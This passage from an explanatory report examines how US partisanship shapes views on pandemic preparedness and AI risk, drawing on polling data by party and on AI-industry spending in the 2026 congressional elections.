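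The reversal on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines may be the most important one for catastrophic risk. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise that virus. Manufacturers can change the instructions quickly when a new virus appears, and two of the main Warp Speed vaccines used the technology. In May 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled its contract with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. In August it began to wind down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, arguing that such vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, a claim many scientists disputed.

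The decision did not reflect a settled Republican position. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, criticised it, and Trump continued to take credit for Warp Speed. But the party's early association with the vaccine technology did little to protect it. Five years after Republican legislators were praising the speed of these vaccines, a Republican administration was cancelling work on the next ones.

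### The laboratory and the World Health Organization

Republicans are more alarmed than Democrats about one aspect of the COVID-19 pandemic, its possible origin in a laboratory. The origin is still disputed: the virus may have passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. American intelligence agencies have disagreed, and those that favour the laboratory explanation have mostly expressed low confidence. In early 2023, 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats told YouGov that the virus probably or definitely came from a Chinese laboratory.

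Despite this 32-point gap, most people in both parties agreed. A shift among Democrats may partly explain this. Many of them dismissed the lab-leak theory in 2020, when Trump was promoting it, and it became easier to take seriously after Biden ordered an intelligence review in 2021.

People who believe in a laboratory leak have a reason to worry about *gain-of-function* research, a loose term for experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous. Conservatives often resist regulation, but those who associate this research with China and with federal health officials they distrust see new controls on laboratories as a restraint on their opponents.

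Presidents of both parties have restricted gain-of-function research, and their positions don't divide neatly by party. Obama's administration paused funding for some of it in 2014, and Trump's lifted the pause in 2017. Biden's administration issued a stricter review policy in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and a pause on such federally funded research elsewhere until his officials could replace Biden's policy. Polls on the research are scarce, and many people have probably heard of it only in arguments about where COVID-19 came from.

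US membership of the WHO now changes with the presidency. Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave, blaming the organisation's handling of the pandemic and its closeness to China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump ordered withdrawal again on his first day back, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. His administration also rejected changes to the international rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The public is divided in the same way. In a 2024 Pew survey, about twice as many Democrats as Republicans said the country benefited from membership.

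A country that joins and leaves international health organizations every four to eight years loses more than one that consistently stays in or stays out. Tracking new viruses depends on laboratories and governments sharing samples over many years, and they have less reason to build arrangements with a country that may soon leave.

### Where the parties still agree

Congress still passes bipartisan laws on biological threats. In December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, using a bill by Burr and Patty Murray, a Democrat. Three years later, with support from both parties, it restricted federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. But the 2022 law did not guarantee that the pandemic office would function, and Trump's second administration left it largely unstaffed.

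Biden's and Trump's administrations have also both supported the screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which companies that sell custom-made DNA check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen and can refuse to supply it. Biden's officials wrote screening rules in 2024 that applied to buyers with federal funding. In his order on risky research, Trump told his officials to revise or replace those rules to make screening more comprehensive and easier to enforce.

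Voters of both parties seem to agree most on measures that require nothing of them personally. In March 2020 both parties' supporters accepted travel restrictions but divided over whether to avoid other people. Screening DNA orders affects a few companies and their customers, and a ban on funding Chinese laboratories affects hardly any Americans. But most voters have also heard very little about DNA screening, and it has never been a campaign issue. Both were true of COVID-19 in the first days of January 2020.

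## Which party's voters worry more about AI, and how has that changed?

Democrats now worry more than Republicans about AI, but Republicans worried more in every Pew survey from 2021 to 2024. The gap closed in 2025, in the first months of Donald Trump's second term, and Democrats became the more worried party a year later. Unlike DNA screening, AI is familiar to most Americans. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 76% of adults said in the summer of 2026 that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

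### The reversal in Pew's yearly question

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives results for six years. The table's gap is the Republican share minus the Democratic share, so a negative number means Democrats were more concerned.

| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited (%) | Democrats more concerned than excited (%) | Gap (points) |
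|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as the chatbot ChatGPT became widely known, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap hardly changed. Since 2023, Republicans and Democrats have each moved ten points, in opposite directions.

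Few Republicans have become enthusiastic about AI. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were more excited than concerned went from 9% to 10%, while the share who felt both equally rose from 31% to 40%. Among Democrats, 9% were more excited than concerned in 2026. The parties now differ over whether AI is mainly worrying or equally worrying and exciting.

The 2025 survey had 5,023 participants (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). A survey of that size has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points on each party's share, 3.5 on the gap between the parties and 5 on a change in that gap. If the 2026 survey was about as large, the six-point change in the gap since 2025 only just exceeds what chance could produce. The 20-point change since 2023 is far too large to be due to chance.

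Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among the more moderate supporters of either party. If liberals are about half of all Democrats and conservatives about two-thirds of all Republicans, each group moved its party's overall figure by about 9 points (0.5 × 18 and 0.67 × 14), which is nearly all of the Democratic rise and the Republican fall.

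A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 fits this pattern. The share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years among all voters and by 13 among liberals. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, so Zaller's model would predict that they move first.

As with climate change, part of the shift may come from people who changed their party and not their minds.

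### How the gap depends on the question

Seven points is a small gap by American standards, well below the 15-point average gap on Pew's political values in 1994. Gaps on other AI questions are very different. The table below compares nine questions from 2026. Annenberg, YouGov (2026), Napolitan News Service (2026) and Pew, in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), published their own results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Newsmax gives the figures for an NBC News poll. The last two rows group people by their 2024 presidential vote and come from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

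| Answer | Pollster and month | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June | 49 | 56 | −7 |
| Negative feelings about AI | NBC News, February–March | 33 | 56 | −23 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | about 50 | about 75 | about −25 |
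| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 58 | 80 | −22 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | Pew, February | 61 | 74 | −13 |
| Light regulation is a bigger risk than strict regulation that might let China lead | Napolitan, March | 48 | 42 | +6 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September | 61 | 72 | −11 |
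| AI development should pause | Politico, September | 44 | 58 | −14 |

The two questions about pace have almost the same wording, but the gap between the parties was 5 points on one and about 25 on the other. The parties may have moved apart over a summer in which AI executives called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea. But different pollsters asked the questions, with different samples and methods, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

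The partisan gap on regulation nearly disappears when the question isn't about the current government. Napolitan asked voters which of two dangers was greater, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats said light regulation, though a six-point difference could easily be noise in a sample of 1,000 voters. Annenberg instead asked respondents to judge what the government had done so far, which in 2026 partly meant judging Trump.

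After Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, Republicans became more confident that the government would regulate AI effectively, and Democrats became less confident. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that it would. By February 2026, that share had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 20 among Democrats. Republicans were already the more trusting party early in Trump's term. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do so (54%), and Republicans were less likely (33%).

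Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24% of all respondents expected no difference between the two, more than on any other issue. Annenberg reasonably calls AI less polarised than immigration or inflation, but the gap is still wide enough that opinions of Trump could heavily influence answers about his government's AI policy.

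### Catastrophe, jobs, children and data centres

Pew's yearly question is about AI in daily life, so someone could be more concerned than excited because of cheating in schools, lost jobs or the end of humanity. The series therefore can't show whether Democrats have become more afraid of a catastrophe.

In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for the environment (58% to 37%) and for jobs (66% to 50%) over the next ten years. The gap was 9 points on both children's safety online (66% to 57%) and personal privacy (74% to 65%). The margin of error on these gaps is between 7 and 8 points, so the 9-point gaps are barely distinguishable from zero.

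The widest of these gaps is on the environment, which already divided the parties before AI became a concern. People seem to have extended that disagreement to AI, as participants in the Zika experiment did to the virus when a news story linked it to global warming. Privacy and children's safety were less closely identified with one party, and most people in both parties expected AI to make these problems worse.

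New data centres are unpopular with both parties too. By the summer, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed building them in their own area. Someone can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having an opinion about whether AI could escape human control. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate channels of hostility to AI. Testing whether they are separate would require comparing the same people's answers to questions about both.

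Few polls ask directly about catastrophe and also give results by party. In Politico's September poll, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That 11-point gap is larger than the one on Pew's question about daily life. Talking Points Memo and The Blaze both concluded from Politico's poll that the two sides hardly differed. They are right about the most pessimistic answer, since 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk, and 29% and 27% saw a moderate one.

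That gap may not be new. In April 2023, when Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats on Pew's question, slightly more Democrats than Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two polls used different questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the partisan gap in fear of catastrophe may not have reversed when the gap in everyday concern did.

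The wording of these questions matters even more than party. In the survey that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A person who thinks extinction is unlikely could still see a moderate risk of it and be somewhat concerned.

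A single survey question about extinction combines two fears, that people will use AI to harm humanity and that AI systems will act on their own. These call for different safeguards. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Democrats and Republicans came closest to agreeing about loss of control in the AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, it was easy to agree because the question didn't mention any sacrifice.

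The parties disagree more when safety requires giving something up. In Politico's poll, Harris voters favoured a pause in AI development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Trump voters were particularly likely to put a high priority on staying ahead of other countries, including China (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans also cared more than Democrats about competing with China and growing the economy, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. Some Republicans evidently take the danger of AI seriously but think falling behind other countries would be worse.

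### Why did the parties change places?

Events explain the overall level of worry better than the gap between the parties. The spread of ChatGPT raised concern about equally in both parties, and the dispute over data centres had a similar effect in 2026. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to nearby data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition also rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people interviewed in both surveys, which shows that people changed their minds. Events could push the parties in opposite directions only if their supporters interpreted the same news differently, and that difference would also need an explanation.

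A simple political explanation is that people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge. Republicans were more concerned under Biden, and Democrats are more concerned under Trump. As with worry about the global economy, the change of president could be enough to cause this shift, even if nobody knew either president's views on AI.

The timing only loosely fits the change of president. Republican concern had already dropped by 4 points in Pew's August 2024 survey, before the election, though a change that small could be due to chance. In June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, the parties were level. The partisan gap in trust in the government's ability to regulate AI had reversed by March 2025, so worry about AI seems to have changed more slowly than trust in the government to regulate it. Pew's series also covers only one change of president,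 and much else happened in AI during the same months.

Trump's enthusiasm for AI could have added to the effect by reassuring his supporters and alarming his opponents. Axios suggests that it reassured his supporters in a report on the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The difference for its rival Anthropic was 1 point. Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

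This is roughly what we would expect if Republicans took their opinion of AI companies from the president. But Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th, so Democrats may simply think better of Anthropic. The reputation scores are also not percentages of people, so a 12-point difference in reputation can't be compared with a 12-point party gap.

Republican voters have not followed Trump very far on AI policy. A Politico *Poll* (2026) in May found that only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies. Republicans also turned against local data centres while his administration was trying to get more built.

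One reason may be that Republican voters have heard Republican politicians on both sides. In 2025, 17 Republican governors opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They attribute the broad early support for AI regulation partly to the lack of established party cues and settled coalitions. They also identify possible triggers for a partisan split, including disputes over how to define the problem and which policy tools to use.

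Many voters still don't associate AI policy with either party. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on it. When NBC News asked which party would handle AI better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side better equipped to deal with AI, according to the Associated Press story carried by Daily Sabah. It is hard for voters to adopt their party's position on AI if they don't know what it is, although they can still react to Trump.

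Another possibility is that people have changed their minds about who will gain from AI. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% to 75% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. New fears about jobs could help explain why Democrats became more concerned, but not why Republicans became less so. Even for Democrats, it is unclear whether the fears about jobs came first, because someone who has come to dislike AI because of the politicians and executives who promote it may also expect it to destroy more jobs.

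In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and workers. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, produced four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The researchers concluded that beliefs about AI's economic effects were already dividing voters along existing party lines and that politicians could easily exploit this.

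YouGov collected the answers in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers then worked. Republicans were still more concerned than Democrats on Pew's question that year, so the survey can't show whether the beliefs it measured changed during the reversal. It also can't show whether those beliefs shaped people's politics or their politics shaped the beliefs.

Age probably explains little of the change in the gap between the parties. Axios points out that younger voters lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs, but they would have to make up a much larger share of one party than the other to move the gap much. If people under 30 made up 20% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, and worry rose by 8 points more among them than among everyone else, the gap would move by about 0.6 points (0.08 × 8), compared with the 20 points it moved on Pew's question.

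No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether party cues affect views on AI policy by varying them at random, as Cohen did with welfare and Barber and Pope did with Trump's positions. The closest experiments vary the content of the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, describes an experiment on AI's economic costs and benefits run by the US–Canada survey team. Neither experiment was designed to show how Republicans or Democrats respond to learning that Trump supports AI.

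The cause of the reversal is therefore untested. Reaction to Trump and his government is the most plausible part of the explanation, because Democratic concern was flat from 2023 to 2024 and rose only after he returned. The Republican decline is harder to explain because it may have begun before then. An experiment would be fairly easy to design because Republican politicians disagree over regulation. Researchers could truthfully tell some participants about Republicans who favour state AI laws and others about Republicans who want to block them.

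Such an experiment would measure the effect of cues now, which may differ from their effect in 2025. Pew may already have better evidence about the past. It draws its samples from a panel of people who take surveys regularly, so some who answered the AI question in 2023 probably answered it again in 2026. Comparing each person's answers would show how many worried Republicans became less worried, and how many stayed worried and left the party.

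## How did politicians and donors tie pandemic prevention and AI safety to parties?

Voters can follow their party on a risk only after its politicians have taken a position, and donors can influence which politicians reach office. In 2022 one donor spent over $10 million trying to elect a specialist in catastrophic risks to Congress. By 2026 two rival donor networks were fighting over AI in dozens of congressional races.

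### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

In early 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had studied the risks of new technology at research centres in Oxford and Washington, ran for Congress in Oregon's new 6th district. He entered the Democratic primary, the election in which the party's voters choose their candidate, and his main promise was to prevent the next pandemic. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and counts pandemics and AI among its priorities.

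Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, belonged to the same movement. He was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a *super PAC*. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, who said he had never met Bankman-Fried.

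Few people in the district had heard of Flynn before his advertisements ran heavily on television. Rivals and local reporters asked why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about an Oregon seat, and some suspected that he wanted a friendly vote on cryptocurrency. A super PAC close to House Democratic leaders then spent about $1 million more on Flynn. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, objected to the spending, and other candidates jointly condemned it. They included Andrea Salinas, a state legislator who stood to become one of the first Latina members of Congress from Oregon.

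Salinas won the primary in May with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or about 13,000 votes. Protect Our Future had spent roughly $800 for each vote he received.

The result is weak evidence of whether Oregon's Democrats cared about pandemics. Salinas had a record in state politics and Flynn had none, so Flynn might have done worse without the money. But the money became the main story of his campaign. A funder can work much like a party cue, because people who know nothing about preventing pandemics can still form an opinion of the person paying for the advertisements. In this primary, the cue couldn't separate Democrats from Republicans, because only registered Democrats could vote.

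FTX collapsed that November. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. The scandal gave anyone who knew pandemic prevention mainly as his cause a reason to distrust it that was unrelated to the risk of pandemics.

### From Biden's order to the White House accord

National politicians had hardly begun to take sides on AI when Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed local policymakers for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). They ran the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democratic officials supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republican ones, but Republican officials shifted toward majority support between the two surveys, shortly before their national leaders came out against regulation. Many officials also felt too poorly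 informed to make decisions about AI.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required companies training the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

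Voters could now see that the two presidents disagreed about regulating AI, but not whether they disagreed about catastrophic risks, because Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. A Republican could object to those parts and still want someone to check whether an AI model could help build a biological weapon.

The next dispute was over *federal preemption*, in which a single national rule replaces state laws on a subject. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so several states were writing their own. AI companies argued that fifty sets of rules would slow them down in competing with China. Their opponents replied that blocking state laws without passing a strong national one would leave hardly any rules. Supporting preemption does not always mean opposing safety, since a strict national law could replace weaker state laws.

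In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favour, to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Curi (2026) points out in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* that even its chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. He had tried to negotiate a weaker version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, but she had abandoned the deal.

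The 99–1 vote therefore overstates how united the Senate was. Senators who had favoured the moratorium had little to gain from defending it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote shows that preemption without a national standard had become hard to defend in public, but it doesn't show that all 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

Trump kept pursuing preemption in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes both this order and an earlier one that sped up permits and environmental reviews for data centres and opened federal land to them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the companies still needed Congress or the courts to do it.

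By September 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. Republican voters who looked to Trump for a cue could have received conflicting ones about the danger of AI within a few weeks.

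### Disagreements inside each party

Some of Trump's allies had opposed his AI policy from the beginning. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who blamed the policy's unpopularity on David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser. Toscano thought Sacks represented the industry, and he wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child safety campaigners instead. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also defended states' right to make their own rules.

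Democrats are similarly divided. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, then signed a milder transparency bill a year later. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to develop expertise on AI in partnership with AI companies. Abdul El-Sayed, by contrast, campaigned for the Senate in Michigan on creating a cabinet-level AI agency and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called AI the most important issue of the election, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*.

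AI does, however, fit easily into Democrats' existing messages. Weigel found that Democratic candidates who demanded that companies pay more for their data centres' electricity were extending a campaign about the cost of living. Those who accused Republicans of giving technology companies whatever they wanted were repeating a familiar attack on billionaires. Republicans who criticise the industry have to argue against their own president.

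Democrats then campaigned against Republicans who had voted for the moratorium. In late October 2026 a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together began a $4 million advertising campaign against four House Republicans, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. According to Curi, the advertisements criticised them for voting to block state AI laws. The four had voted for a whole budget bill, which also covered taxes and health care. A party-line vote on a large bill can make an issue look partisan even when members of the same party disagree about it, as the Senate's vote six weeks after the House vote suggested they did.

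Polls that Tomorrow Together commissioned in the four districts gave Democrats a lead of seven to ten points on holding AI executives accountable. But in national polls that autumn, most people did not think either party had an advantage on AI.

### Two networks, each with an arm for each party

The larger donors tried to avoid choosing a party. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, punishing candidates who wanted unwelcome regulation and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws.

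Its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that they gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes a main super PAC, an arm called Think Big for Democratic candidates, an arm called American Mission for Republican ones, and a nonprofit that can advertise about AI policy without naming its donors. A Republican strategist and a former Democratic aide run the whole group.

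Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First also has an arm for each party. It supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and more government oversight of AI.

Much of its money comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026. By September, Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, but a restricted gift can pay for other work and leave more of the unrestricted money for campaigns.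 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million.

Both networks had a practical reason to work with both parties, since most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and neither a light national rule nor a strict one is likely to pass with one party's support. Separate arms also let each network speak to each party's voters in their own terms. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican primary candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI, though it referred to investment in American technology and the race against China. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, told the Los Angeles Times that the group was trying to be useful to campaigns instead of always talking about its own issue.

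Curi found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. A viewer who sees an advertisement about immigration doesn't learn what either party thinks about AI, although the candidate it helps will probably know who paid for it.

Some smaller groups did campaign openly on AI. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, attacked both Republicans and Democrats over the issue. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. This directly presented AI regulation to Republicans as their opponents' position. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $81,000 on the race, which its candidate lost.

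### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores was a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the Manhattan seat from which Jerrold Nadler was retiring.

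Bores was not among the favourites, and the attack made him better known. He told Weigel that he appreciated the group's directness and that it sounded terrified of him. Candidates in a crowded primary often struggle to explain how they differ, and Bores could now say that AI billionaires were spending millions to stop him.

Think Big eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who had once worked for Nadler. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat.

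Leading the Future had beaten its target, Bores, but Stan notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Both leading candidates supported safety, so the district's Democrats were not choosing between safety and light regulation. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one, but Bores, its candidate, still came second, as Flynn had in Oregon. Unlike Flynn, Bores had a record in office that explained why people who cared about AI would support him, so the money behind him was less mysterious. It is unclear how many votes either network's spending changed. Without the attack, Bores might have faced fewer hostile advertisements, but he might also have received much less attention and money.

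Leading the Future lost support after its campaign against Bores. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

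Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which he attributed to the public's growing dislike of AI. Another reason to spend early was that Leading the Future considered primaries a more effective place to build candidates' name recognition and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations may be partly right. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, so a lack of money did not keep it out of contested races.

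### Why the reported totals differ

The press has published very different figures for AI spending, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future announced as committed | NDTV Profit |
| $125 million | Money that Leading the Future said it raised in the second half of 2025 | HR NEWS |
| $50.3 million | Money that its main committee reported raising directly | HR NEWS |
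| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries, from federal records | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The first three figures are for money coming in. Leading the Future said it had $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. It had only just begun to advertise for candidates, so it is very unlikely to have spent the other $55 million of the $125 million. Much of the total had probably only been pledged, or belonged to other parts of the network that report elsewhere.

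The spending figures are harder to reconcile. The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the $79 million for all AI super PACs. The larger total probably includes running costs, general advertising about AI policy, and spending on state races such as the Florida governor's race. The networks may also count transfers to other committees, like the $3 million that Public First gave to one supporting Scott Wiener. Totals for the Bores race also differ, with $23.1 million from Stan's figures and $21.3 million from Sledge's analysis of federal records.

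The most useful estimate of the money that reached congressional races is $79 million, because it comes from a tracker that follows spending seat by seat. That is a large sum for one issue but not for the election as a whole, in which Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### What happened to the candidates

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. With a few contests undecided, they had at least 54 seats in the Senate and 228 in the House, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

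Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. But Leading the Future had mostly backed candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance could expect about 41 winners (38 + 3.2), even if its money changed no votes.

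Competitive races are more informative. The table shows eight of them, with amounts from White, except for Montana's, which come from Stan. "Primary" means the group spent its money helping the candidate win the Republican nomination.

| Race | AI group's choice | Amount | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham | $4.1 million | Lost |
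| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Mike Rogers | $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First backed Rhett Marques (primary) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Susan Collins | $810,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First opposed Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Lost |
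| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (primary) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (primary) | $263,000 | Won |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of whether the AI money supported or opposed them and whether its donors wanted light or strict regulation. Their party explains these results much better than the money does.

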